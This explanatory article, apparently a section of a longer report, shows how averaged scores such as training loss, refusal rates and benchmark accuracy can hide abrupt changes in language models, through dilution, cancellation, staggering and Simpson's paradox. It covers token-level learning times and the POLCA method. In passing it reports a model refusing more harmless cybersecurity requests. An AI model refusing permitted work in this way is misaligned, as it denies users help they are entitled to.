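# How average scores hide abrupt changes in the behaviour of AI models

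## What an average score is and what counts as an abrupt shift

An aggregate score is a single number that evaluators get by averaging results over many test items, groups or behaviours. Developers of language models, the AI systems that read and write text, rely on such scores from early training through to the decision to release a model. But the average can stay the same while behaviour changes. Suppose an old and a new version of a model each decline to answer 44% of the same prompts. Refusals in one category may have tripled while refusals in the others fell enough to offset the increase. Someone who looks only at the overall refusal rate will conclude that the update did not change refusals.

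Developers' own documents contain milder versions of this. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the models performed much like their predecessors on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, and very rarely refused harmless requests. It also found some regressions in how they responded to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. Because Anthropic had looked at those conversations separately, it was able to largely deal with the regressions by changing the standing instructions that its chat application gives the model.

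### How developers make a language model and which averages they watch

A language model is a neural network: layers of simple processing units, with connections between them whose numerical strengths go by the name of weights. Training adjusts the weights in stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. For a language model the examples are text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict the next token. The penalty for a prediction is small where the model gave the true next token a high probability and large where it gave it a low one. Training loss, the number that developers watch at this stage, is the average penalty. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise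 Token Learning*, write the loss on a fixed set of text as a plain mean,

L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N,

where ℓ₁ is the penalty on the first token and N is the number of tokens. A common conjunction and the last step of a calculation count equally in this sum.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with text about governors, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped. The first of those later stages is fine-tuning, in which developers continue training with the same kind of loss but on a much smaller set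 of questions with good answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score the quality of any answer with a single number. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. During this stage, developers watch the mean reward over a batch of answers. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for the real objective, and "proxy reward" is the usual term for a score that training maximises in place of what the designers want. For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer.

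Developers typically alternate this later training with tests until the results meet their specifications. They usually measure benchmark accuracy (the share of a fixed set of problems that the model solves) and the refusal rate (the share of prompts that it declines to answer). These averages can change a lot. Lambert reports that when the Allen Institute for AI revised only the later training of its small model OLMoE, the average over popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. That increase shows that the revision helped overall, but not whether every benchmark score rose or a few rose a lot.

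A test can lose information before any scores are averaged. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) points out that a test which records only "refused" or "answered" cannot establish whether the model was safe, over-cautious, incapable or confused about the instruction. For example, Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests to its programming tool and found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Both changes would raise the refusal rate on a mixed set of prompts, though only the first is an improvement.

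### Gap, difference and abrupt shift

An item is one unit of a test, which can be a prompt, a problem or a token to predict. Items that share a property, such as a harm category, a language or a required skill, form a group. Disaggregation means reporting results by group, behaviour or single item.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model from one moment of its training, so the spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can later date a change. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied fifty training runs of small language models with 154 checkpoints each: one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one from every thousandth step up to 143,000. The models train on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so for most of the run neighbouring checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart. To save computing, the team measured benchmark accuracy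 in that stretch only at every ten-thousandth step, or about every 21 billion tokens.

The ten runs at each model size differ in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, here the initial weights and the order and packing of the text, so they serve as independent repetitions. Most of the fifty runs behaved alike, but van der Wal and colleagues identified two outliers, both at the largest size, whose loss spiked during training and whose final accuracy fell well away from that of the other seeds. A researcher with only one of those two runs could easily have mistaken an accident for a property of models of that size. Repetition can also help rule out chance as the explanation for a sudden change. Wang and colleagues show examples of single tokens on which the loss drops sharply at nearly the same point in three independent runs.

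We can use these terms to distinguish three findings that people often confuse. The first is a standing gap, which is a disparity between groups at one time. For instance, general-purpose models perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data. An overall accuracy figure hides this gap, but the gap may have been the same size for years, so its existence isn't evidence that anything changed.

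The difference between two versions' average scores doesn't show how the change is distributed over the items. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) notes that the same two-point gain in accuracy can occur when every item improves slightly, when a minority improves greatly while the rest stay the same, or when many items improve and nearly as many get worse. Individual items can also change much more than the average does. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions in 32 model-benchmark pairings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median change in the average score was 0.0068, while the median of the mean absolute change per item was 0.0678, about ten times as much. Some of the second figure may be noise, since random fluctuations cancel out in an ordinary mean but add up in a mean of absolute values.

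An abrupt shift is a large change in the rate of a behaviour, confined to a short stretch of training, model size or releases. To establish one, researchers need measurements along that axis, and more than two of them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, locate the start of what they call a breakthrough with a formula that uses three equally spaced points. For a quantity f at step t, they compute

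[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

the change over the next interval minus the change over the last one, and look for the step where this is largest. If a model shows some behaviour in 10%, 12% and 40% of cases at successive checkpoints, the result at the middle one is 28 − 2 = 26 points. If the rates are 10%, 25% and 40%, it is zero. Someone who had tested only the first and last checkpoints would have found 10% and 40% either way, and could not tell the jump from the slope.

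Every curve, even a very gentle one, has a point where it bends most, so finding that point with the formula does not prove that the change was abrupt. It also matters how large the change was and how it compares with the ordinary variation before and after. An abrupt change does not have to be discontinuous in the mathematical sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of models, uses the popular term "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, and explicitly does not assume that behaviour and structure change together or in a single leap. A rise that takes 500 training steps looks vertical on a chart of 143,000 steps but gradual when the model is tested every ten steps.

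Developmental psychologists have met the same difficulty with children. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) took daily records of 32 motor skills over infants' first 18 months and deleted observations to imitate less frequent visits. One infant went from not standing to standing overnight, while another switched between the two 21 times over several weeks. With monthly observations, both records show a single clean step. Sparse measurement has the opposite effect on height. Daily measurements show that an infant can grow 1.65 cm in one day after days or weeks without growth, but measurements every three months produce the smooth curve of a standard growth chart. Sparse measurement can therefore create a false jump or hide a real one. The right interval is also hard to choose in advance, because it depends on the shape of the change being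 measured. In the infants' data, intervals longer than a week severely distorted that shape.

Public releases of AI models are sparse measurements of this kind, and many things change at once between releases. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three successive OpenAI models on 100 olympiad mathematics problems, running each model 50 times on each problem. Accuracy was 45.7% for GPT-5.4, 53.0% for GPT-5.5 and 48.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who moved straight from the oldest to the newest would see a gain of 3.2 points and miss the rise and fall in between. Even someone with all three scores could not tell when the loss began during the development of GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether it was sudden.

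### Why people average

Averaging is still useful, most basically because it reduces noise. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. When Cacioli compared two versions of a Llama model using one answer per question, 329 of about 2,000 questions seemed to change from right to wrong or the reverse. With ten answers per question, 83 of those 329 showed no reliable change. These random differences largely cancel out over many items. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate from a sample and the true value, shrinks with the square root of the number of items. For a refusal rate of 44%, it is about five percentage points with 100 independent prompts and one point with 2,500.

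Averages also make comparison and planning possible. The loss of a language model falls along a regular curve as developers add data, computing power or model size, so they use the curve to decide how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. The loss on a single token could not be used this way. People also have to make decisions about models, as when a vendor retires a commercial model and companies that build products on it must move to its successor. Xu and Wu study what aggregate scores leave out, but they grant that these scores remain useful summaries of overall capability. Reynolds likewise accepts a plain pass or fail where the property being tested is stable and has a suitable structure, and where the rule that produces the verdict is justified.

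Averaging is meant to protect against noise, but an average reported without its uncertainty loses much of that protection. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call benchmarks indispensable in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, but they cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also advise against merging capability, robust behaviour and a company's openness into a single safety score, because strength in one can offset weakness in another. A developer that bases its decisions mainly on total scores can release a model with a fault that those scores do not show, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

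Researchers suspected that averages hide sudden changes long before language models existed. According to *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, the psychologist Krechevsky insisted in the 1930s that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying individuals. Later researchers averaged the learning curves of many animals and came to think of learning as slow and gradual, although many of the animals had gone from novice to expert quickly, at different times.

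For AI models, we need evidence on two questions. The first is whether abrupt shifts occur under smooth averages, and how often. This matters greatly for safety testing because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues, tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the finished model if a dangerous capability can appear after a small increase in training or size. The second is whether evaluators can find such shifts with a reasonable amount of computing time and test data. Testing each additional checkpoint takes computing time, and dividing a test set into groups leaves fewer items in each. For example, if 2,500 prompts are split evenly into 20 categories, the standard error of a 44% refusal rate within one category rises above four percentage points.

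## The arithmetic by which averages hide change

Arithmetic can show how large an abrupt change in a model's behaviour could be while its average score stays flat or moves smoothly, but only experiments can establish whether such a change happens.

Divide the items of a test into groups so that each item belongs to exactly one. If w₁ is the share of items in group 1 and r₁ is the rate of the behaviour in that group, and so on for the other groups, the aggregate score is a weighted sum:

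A = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

The weights add up to 1. Between two versions of a model both the rates and the weights can change, and the change in the average splits exactly into two parts:

ΔA = (w̄₁Δr₁ + w̄₂Δr₂ + …) + (r̄₁Δw₁ + r̄₂Δw₂ + …)

Δ means the new value minus the old, and a bar means the midpoint between the two. The first bracket is the change within groups, and the second is the change in the mix of groups.

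Demographers use this kind of split because a country's death rate depends on both the risk of dying at each age and how many old people there are. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, proved a version for continuous change. In their formula, the second part is the covariance between the groups' rates and the groups' relative growth, so it is positive when the groups with the highest rates grow fastest. The Dutch death rate, for example, rose from 8.63 to 8.70 per thousand people between 1991 and 1997, or by about 0.012 a year. Falling mortality at given ages lowered it by 0.075 a year, but the changing age structure raised it by 0.087, so the fall in mortality can't be seen from the total alone.

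A developer who runs the same test set on both versions keeps the weights constant. The second bracket is then zero, and the change in the average is a weighted average of the changes in the groups. So if the average rises by ten points, at least one group must have risen by ten points or more. But a small change in the average doesn't show that the changes in the groups were small.

### Dilution

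Suppose medical questions make up 2% of a test, and the refusal rate on them jumps from 10% to 60% while everything else stays the same. The average moves by 0.02 × 50 = 1 percentage point. That is about the standard error of a 44% refusal rate measured on 2,500 prompts, so most evaluators would dismiss it as noise. A group with 0.1% of the items can't move the average by more than 0.1 percentage points, even if the model goes from never refusing those items to always refusing them.

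The weights usually reflect how many questions a test's makers collected on each subject, which may have little to do with how much each subject matters. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) reports how evenly models' performance was spread over the subdomains of 19 benchmarks. Removing questions from overrepresented subdomains changed the overall scores substantially on the uneven benchmarks, but much less on the even ones. In the English-language comparison of *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of pairs of models swapped places between science questions and questions on art and sports, so the share of science questions can also help determine which model ranks higher overall. These results concern existing differences in performance, but the same weights determine how much an abrupt change in one subject moves the average.

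### Cancellation

The two versions of a model described at the outset can both refuse 44% of prompts because changes in different categories cancel out. Suppose the category in which refusals tripled has a weight of 0.2, and its refusal rate rose from 20% to 60% while the rate in the other categories fell from 50% to 40%. The average is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 44% before the change and 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44% after it. The first category's eight-point contribution to the average offsets the eight-point drop from the others.

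The smaller a group is, the less the remaining items have to change to offset a jump in it. For a jump of J points in a group with weight w, they have to change by J × w/(1 − w) points in the opposite direction. In the example above, that is a quarter of the jump. For a group with 2% of the items, it is about a fiftieth, so a drift of about one point elsewhere offsets a jump of 50.

Exact cancellation would be a coincidence if groups changed independently, but developers often adjust a model until its overall refusal rate is back within an accepted range, which can produce cancellation without anyone knowing which categories moved. Reinforcement learning also links groups, because the algorithm maximises mean reward and can do so by trading losses on some problems for gains on others. An update that gains three points on 95% of the problems and loses thirty on the other 5% still raises the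 average by 1.35 points. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such trades after models were trained on single operations in four invented algebraic systems. Average performance could improve while success on particular problems fell, including on some of the single operations.

### Staggering

Suppose a model acquires a hundred equally weighted behaviours, one every thousand training steps, and each goes from 0% to 100% in a single step. The average rises by one percentage point every thousand steps. On a chart of the whole run, this looks like a straight line, although no behaviour improved gradually.

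At any moment, the average is the share of behaviours that have switched on, so the shape of its curve depends only on when they switch. Evenly spaced switches give a straight line, and switches that cluster around the middle of training give an S-shaped curve. If all the behaviours switch on together, the average jumps too. Abrupt shifts are therefore hidden only when they are spread out in time and each contributes little to the average.

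Averaging people's learning curves causes the same problem as averaging those of animals. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015) simulates 50 learners who sort objects into two categories. Each learner guesses until they discover the rule, then is almost always right, but they discover it at different times. The average therefore rises gently throughout the experiment, although no individual learner improves that way. The paper cites a warning by the psychologist Estes that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve. For example, the average would look the same if every learner improved slowly at the same pace.

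The jumps reappear when researchers line up learners at the moment each one improved, instead of at the start of the experiment. When Smith and Ell did this with data from real people, average accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points between two successive blocks of six trials. The method exaggerates the jump, because each learner's moment of improvement is defined as the start of a long run of high scores, so the block just before it must be a low one. To measure this bias, Smith and Ell simulated 676 kinds of learner whose true improvement they had set themselves. The bias was negligible for a jump as large as the one in their data. Researchers can also line up the behaviours of an AI model by when each one improved, as Wang and colleagues did with the losses on single tokens in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*.

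### Changing mix and Simpson's paradox

Dilution, cancellation and staggering can all occur on a fixed test set. When developers measure refusals in live traffic, the mix of requests can change too, and the average can then move in the opposite direction to every group. In the following example, the model becomes more likely to refuse both kinds of request:

| Requests | Share before | Refused before | Share after | Refused after |
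|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10% | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| Harmless | 90% | 2% | 95% | 3% |
| All | 100% | 10.8% | 100% | 7.6% |

The overall refusal rate fell by 3.2 points. By the formula for splitting a change, higher refusal rates within the groups added 1.3 points, and the smaller share of harmful requests subtracted 4.5 points. If the mix of requests had stayed the same, the overall rate would have risen to 12.2%.

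Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces the paper's numbers. Treated patients recovered more often than untreated ones among men (61% against 57%) and among women (44% against 40%), yet the overall recovery rate was 50% with or without treatment. The difference disappears in the total because women, who recovered less often than men, made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones.

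This kind of reversal is impossible if the groups have the same weights in both averages. It is also impossible if every group's new rate is higher than every group's old rate, because an average cannot fall outside the range of the rates it combines. Refusal rates easily fail this second condition, since the new rate on harmless requests (3%) is far below the old rate on harmful ones (90%).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which reversals occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables, but cautions that this figure depends on the sampling assumptions. Those assumptions may not suit live traffic. If a model starts refusing more harmful requests, some of the people who sent them may go elsewhere, and the share of harmful requests would then shrink as the model became stricter.

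The term "Simpson's paradox" is also used more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies it to tests of whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The overall comparison showed no such side effect, but in ambiguous contexts the results for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability got significantly worse. If the questions are the same before and after training, each group's weight in the average stays the same, so such a pattern must come from dilution or cancellation. A developer can therefore rule out a true reversal by keeping the test set fixed, but dilution and cancellation can still occur.

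The overall rate correctly describes how many of its requests the service turns away, which someone planning an appeals team's workload needs to know. It is misleading only as a measure of whether the model has become more or less willing to refuse.

### The quantization model

Dilution and staggering together might explain why the loss of a language model falls so regularly as developers increase the model's size N. The curve is roughly a power law,

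L(N) − L∞ ∝ N^(−α),

where L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches. Each tenfold increase in size reduces the part of the loss above the floor by the same factor. Yet some individual abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way to reconcile the two observations.

They assume that predicting text requires a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Models acquire the most useful quanta first. The share of predictions that depend on the k-th quantum follows a power law,

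p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each prediction depends on exactly one quantum, and the average loss on those predictions is b before the model learns the quantum and a lower value, a, afterwards.

The shares p_k are the weights of a weighted sum. After the model has learned the first n quanta, its mean loss is

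L_n = a(p₁ + … + p_n) + b(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

All that remains is to add up the shares of the quanta that the model still lacks. For large n, this sum is close to the area under the curve k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity, which is n^(−α)/α, divided by ζ(α+1). Therefore

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1)),

which is a power law in the number of quanta learned.

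With α = 1, the first quantum accounts for 61% of predictions, the tenth for 0.6% and the hundredth for 0.006%. When the model learns the hundredth quantum, the loss on the predictions that need it drops from b to a, but the mean loss falls by only 0.006% of that amount. The avoidable loss is down to 5.8% of its initial value after ten quanta and 0.6% after a hundred. Real language models improve far more slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for the Pythia family of models, so a tenfold increase in size removes only about 17% of the avoidable loss.

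Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), so a model ten times larger holds ten times as many quanta. The exponent for size is then α. They also assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum. Only very large training sets contain enough examples of rare quanta, which lowers the exponent for data to α/(α+1). The same exponent applies to training steps if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

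The derivation still works if some of its assumptions change. For instance, if the loss before learning is higher for rarer quanta, the formula has an extra logarithmic factor, but the curve still approaches a power law as n grows.

Michaud and colleagues then built an artificial task that satisfies the assumptions about the data. It has 500 subtasks, and each input consists of 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it indicates the subtask, which is to report whether the number of ones among three particular task bits is odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped. These drops came at different times for different subtasks, and the mean loss fell smoothly as a power law.

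The exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 but the measured one was about 0.45, because the network learned rare subtasks faster than it would under the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) confirms that the theory usually underestimates this exponent. It also shows that if frequencies fall in exact proportion to 1/k, as word frequencies roughly do, the predicted exponent for model size is zero, which contradicts observation.

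Researchers still use and extend the model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies it to cases where developers have run short of new text. Training on the same text again does not add rare skills, so the benefit of a larger language model depends on how much distinct text is available.

The model also suggests why some benchmark scores jump and others rise gradually. A score should jump at some model size if the benchmark requires one quantum, or several that are close together in the order of learning, and should rise gradually if the quanta it requires are far apart in that order.

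### What a smooth curve leaves open

The quantization model assumes that every skill is learned abruptly and shows that the loss curve can still be smooth. It therefore can't prove that learning is abrupt. Gradual learning could produce the same curve, because if the loss on every token fell gradually along one power law, the mean would follow that law too.

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) derives the jumps instead of assuming them, in a simplified setting where a small network learns to imitate a sum of many components of decreasing strength. It proves that ordinary step-by-step training makes almost no progress on a component for a long time and then learns it within a comparatively short interval. Weaker components take longer. If the strength of the p-th component is proportional to 1/p, the network learns it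 at a time roughly proportional to p, and the total error falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the training time. Gradual adjustment of the weights can therefore produce both abrupt learning of individual components and a smooth decline in total error. But the proof requires random, unstructured inputs, components that do not overlap, and a restricted class of functions, and text meets none of these conditions.

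Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. In the language models they examined, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of at just one. They can explain this by supposing that most tokens depend on many quanta, but this makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small jumps can imitate any gradual improvement.

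A sharp curve for a single token or task doesn't prove an abrupt change either. The choice of metric can make gradual progress look abrupt, and Michaud and colleagues note that some of their sharpest token curves could be due to noise. They suggest training several models of each size with different seeds and checking whether the loss on such a token, averaged over the seeds, still drops sharply. But if the drop comes at a different size for each seed, the average will decline smoothly, so researchers also need to look at the individual runs.

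## Training loss taken apart by token and by skill

A smooth average can result from either sudden or gradual learning, so researchers have to track the loss on single tokens or the accuracy on single skills over many checkpoints of a training run. The best-known early findings came from researchers who picked a skill in advance and watched for a jump. In 2022, Power and colleagues described grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples in arithmetic and only much later begins to solve new ones. In the same year, Olsson and colleagues linked a jump in language models' ability to learn from earlier text in a prompt to the formation of induction heads. These are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

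*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) repeats the measurement on five public models from the Pythia family. The score for induction heads rose from 0.019 at step 512 (about 1.07 billion tokens) to 0.93 at the next checkpoint, step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens), so nearly the whole change happened within 488 of the run's 143,000 steps. Induction heads rely on other heads that track the previous token, and those had begun to form by step 512, when their score was already about ten times its baseline.

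Kangaslahti and colleagues object that researchers have treated such events as isolated curiosities and the rest of training as predictable. Several groups have since looked for more of these events in the smooth part of the loss curve.

### The learning times of single tokens

Wang and colleagues carried out more than 110 training runs to find out why the mean loss of a language model follows a power law. The loss on each token might follow its own power law, or it might drop within a short interval, at different times for different tokens. To tell these apart, they recorded the loss on every token of a fixed validation set while a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. In further runs they varied the amount of text (1 to 35 billion tokens) or the size of the model (roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each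 trained on 10 billion tokens).

They fitted the loss on each token i with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from one plateau to another:

ℓ_i(t) ≈ c_i + Δ_i [1 − σ(λ_i(t − τ_i))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here t is the training step, c_i is the final loss and Δ_i is the size of the drop. The midpoint of the drop, τ_i, is the token's learning time. λ_i measures how sharp the drop is. The middle 80% of the drop lasts about 4.4/λ_i. Δ_i is negative if the model gets worse at predicting the token.

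The speed at which this curve falls forms a single hump centred on τ_i, which Wang and colleagues call the learning pulse. Its height is Δ_i λ_i/4 and its area is Δ_i, the whole drop. Because the mean loss L is the average of the token losses, the speed at which L falls is the average of the pulses:

−L′(t) = [pulse₁(t) + pulse₂(t) + … + pulse_N(t)] / N.

Now suppose that all the pulses have the same shape g and differ only in position, so that the pulse of token i is g(t − τ_i). Tokens with the same learning time then contribute equally. If p(τ) is the share of tokens with learning time τ, the average becomes

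−L′(t) ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(t − τ) dτ.

This is the convolution of the learning-time spectrum p with the pulse g. It places a copy of g at every learning time, scales each copy in proportion to the number of tokens with that learning time, and adds up the copies.

If the pulse is narrow compared with the stretch over which p changes, the integral is close to p(t) times the area under g. At each step, the mean loss then falls by about the share of tokens the model is learning at that step, multiplied by their average drop. The median drop in the data was about 0.8, so learning 1% of the tokens would lower the mean loss by roughly 0.008. If p falls off as τ^(−(α+1)), the mean loss approaches its floor as t^(−α). This follows from the same sum as in the quantization model, with learning times in place of skill frequencies.

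The measured spectrum fell off approximately as a power law, and convolving it with the average pulse closely reproduced the speed at which the mean loss fell. This was true whether the horizontal axis was training steps, amount of text or model size. In four more runs, which used a much smaller model and varied the training text and how it was split into tokens, the reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in that speed. The average pulses for seven kinds of text were almost identical in shape, but the learning times differed. The model learned tokens from books and general web pages early and tokens from code last. It also learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from the last few words before those that required a long context.

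Wang and colleagues used an artificial task for a cleaner test of whether the spread of learning times determines the shape of the mean loss curve. They trained a small model to evaluate arithmetic expressions with difficulty levels from one to ten, all equally common. The loss on each answer still stayed flat and then dropped, earlier for easier expressions. But the mean loss now fell almost in a straight line, as it should if the spread determines its shape.

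They then used the learning times to speed up training. They used a reference model with 290 million parameters to get learning times for a billion tokens of candidate text. They scored each passage by the share of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and sorted the passages into ten groups by score. They then continued training from step 2,000 with more text from the top groups and less from the bottom ones. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

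### Whether the sigmoid presupposes the step

A sigmoid fit gives a learning time for any token whose loss changes, even one that improves steadily throughout training. The fitted drop can be gradual, since a small λ_i describes a slow decline, but the fitted curve always has two plateaus with one drop between them. Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid to extract the main drop from noisy records, and they don't claim that the losses follow it exactly.

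Some of their checks can't show whether each token improves suddenly. The average of the fitted curves matches the mean loss very closely, but errors in the individual fits can cancel out in that average. The slope of a sigmoid is always a symmetrical hump, so pulses computed from fitted sigmoids will resemble one another however the loss on each token changed. Lining up noisy curves by when each one improved can also exaggerate the jump, the bias that Smith and Ell measured with simulated learners. The artificial arithmetic task can't be used to measure that bias here, because nobody decided in advance how gradually the model would learn each answer. The convolution is valid for wide pulses as well as narrow ones, so a good reconstruction supports the claim that tokens improve at different times, but not that each improves suddenly.

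The faster training doesn't depend on steps in the loss either, since knowing when the loss on a text will fall is enough to choose useful text. In a second version of the experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted a power law to the loss on each whole passage, used it to predict which passages would improve most, and adjusted the mix throughout training. This gave a speedup of about 12%.

The raw curves are better evidence. Wang and colleagues show fifty of them, five from each tenth of the range of learning times, and the losses do drop within limited intervals. But they picked tokens with a strong signal, so these curves may be clearer than most. A direct test would fit a rival curve, such as a power law, to the same tokens and compare the errors. They did not run this test, but they have published the loss records of a million tokens, so others can run it.

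Researchers can avoid the problem by building the separate skills into the task. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 small logical tasks, some much more frequent than others. The loss on each task dropped sharply at a different time, while the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as a typical single-task drop. In another experiment, each task required two skills, one of which it shared with other tasks. The loss on one such task fell partway and levelled off when the network acquired the first skill, then fell again when it acquired the second.

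A single sigmoid has to either merge two such drops or miss one. If most tokens in real text depend on several skills, as Michaud and colleagues suspect, even the loss on one token is an aggregate score.

### Splitting the loss on a single token

Kangaslahti and colleagues developed POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to break down this smaller aggregate. It treats a model with nine million weights as a point in a space of nine million dimensions. Training moves the point, and a direction in this space is a particular combination of changes to the weights. They hope that different skills depend on movement in different directions.

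They first choose the directions. At regular intervals during training, they compute the direction in which the loss curves most strongly, excluding directions already chosen. This requires information from the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. They discard any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole run, because some directions only reflect weights swinging back and forth.

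The next step is to attribute changes in loss to the directions. Between neighbouring checkpoints with weights θ_t and θ_(t+1), the contribution of direction b to the change in loss on example x is approximately

(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance that the weights moved along b),

or ⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ ⟨b, θ_(t+1) − θ_t⟩ in symbols, plus a small correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move 0.1 along one direction, where the slope for some token is −3, and 0.2 along another, where it is +1. The contributions are −0.3 and +0.2. The loss on the token falls by only 0.1, and nobody could guess from that figure that two larger changes had nearly offset each other. Adding up the contributions of one direction from the start of training gives a separate loss curve for each token along that direction.

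Finally, an algorithm takes one direction at a time and clusters the tokens whose curves have similar shapes, so the same token can belong to different clusters for different directions. If a cluster's curve bends most sharply after the ordinary loss has levelled off, Kangaslahti and colleagues call this a hidden breakthrough.

They tested POLCA on a model with nine million parameters that learned to add two three-digit numbers. The model has to compute each digit of the answer and carry a one when the digits to the right add up to ten or more. Clusters of ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions quite well but not the carries. Carries made up at most 51.4% of the tokens in any cluster, which is hardly better than chance, since 45% to 50% of tens and hundreds digits receive a carry if the digits are random. With POLCA, the best cluster consisted of 97.3% carries and contained about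 74% of the relevant ones. With an older method that attributes loss changes to single weights instead of directions, the best cluster consisted of 79.2% carries.

The comparison somewhat favours POLCA. It clusters the tokens separately for each of up to 50 directions, and 97.3% is the best result from any of them, while the ordinary loss curves are clustered only once. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering algorithm's settings to work well on this task. But the second- and third-best clusters still contained 94.6% and 90.3% carries, so the result doesn't depend on a single lucky direction.

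Randomly chosen directions also did well: carries made up 90.2% of their best cluster. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from splitting the loss, rather than from choosing the directions by curvature. Late breakthroughs, however, appeared in 35.5% of clusters with the original directions, 3.1% with random ones, and none with ordinary loss curves. These percentages depend on when each cluster's curve bends most, however slight the bend.

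To study natural language, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster that they could describe by simple grammatical categories. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on one kind of noun phrase rose while the loss on a similar kind fell. The researchers labelled the clusters partly with a program that tags parts of speech and partly by reading the examples themselves.

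The Hessian calculations require a lot of computation for large models, and the arithmetic experiment required measurements every 20 training steps, whereas the public Pythia checkpoints are mostly a thousand steps apart. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that directions that take less computation to find could replace the Hessian with little loss of quality. This looks plausible for recovering the carries, but random directions, which take the least computation, missed nearly all the late breakthroughs.

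These breakthroughs also differ from abrupt shifts in behaviour. POLCA finds sudden changes in one component of the loss, while the full loss on the same tokens may change smoothly. A user sees only the combined effect of all the components. The method can therefore show that a model is acquiring a skill, but evaluators still need to test whether its answers changed.

### Subject and verb

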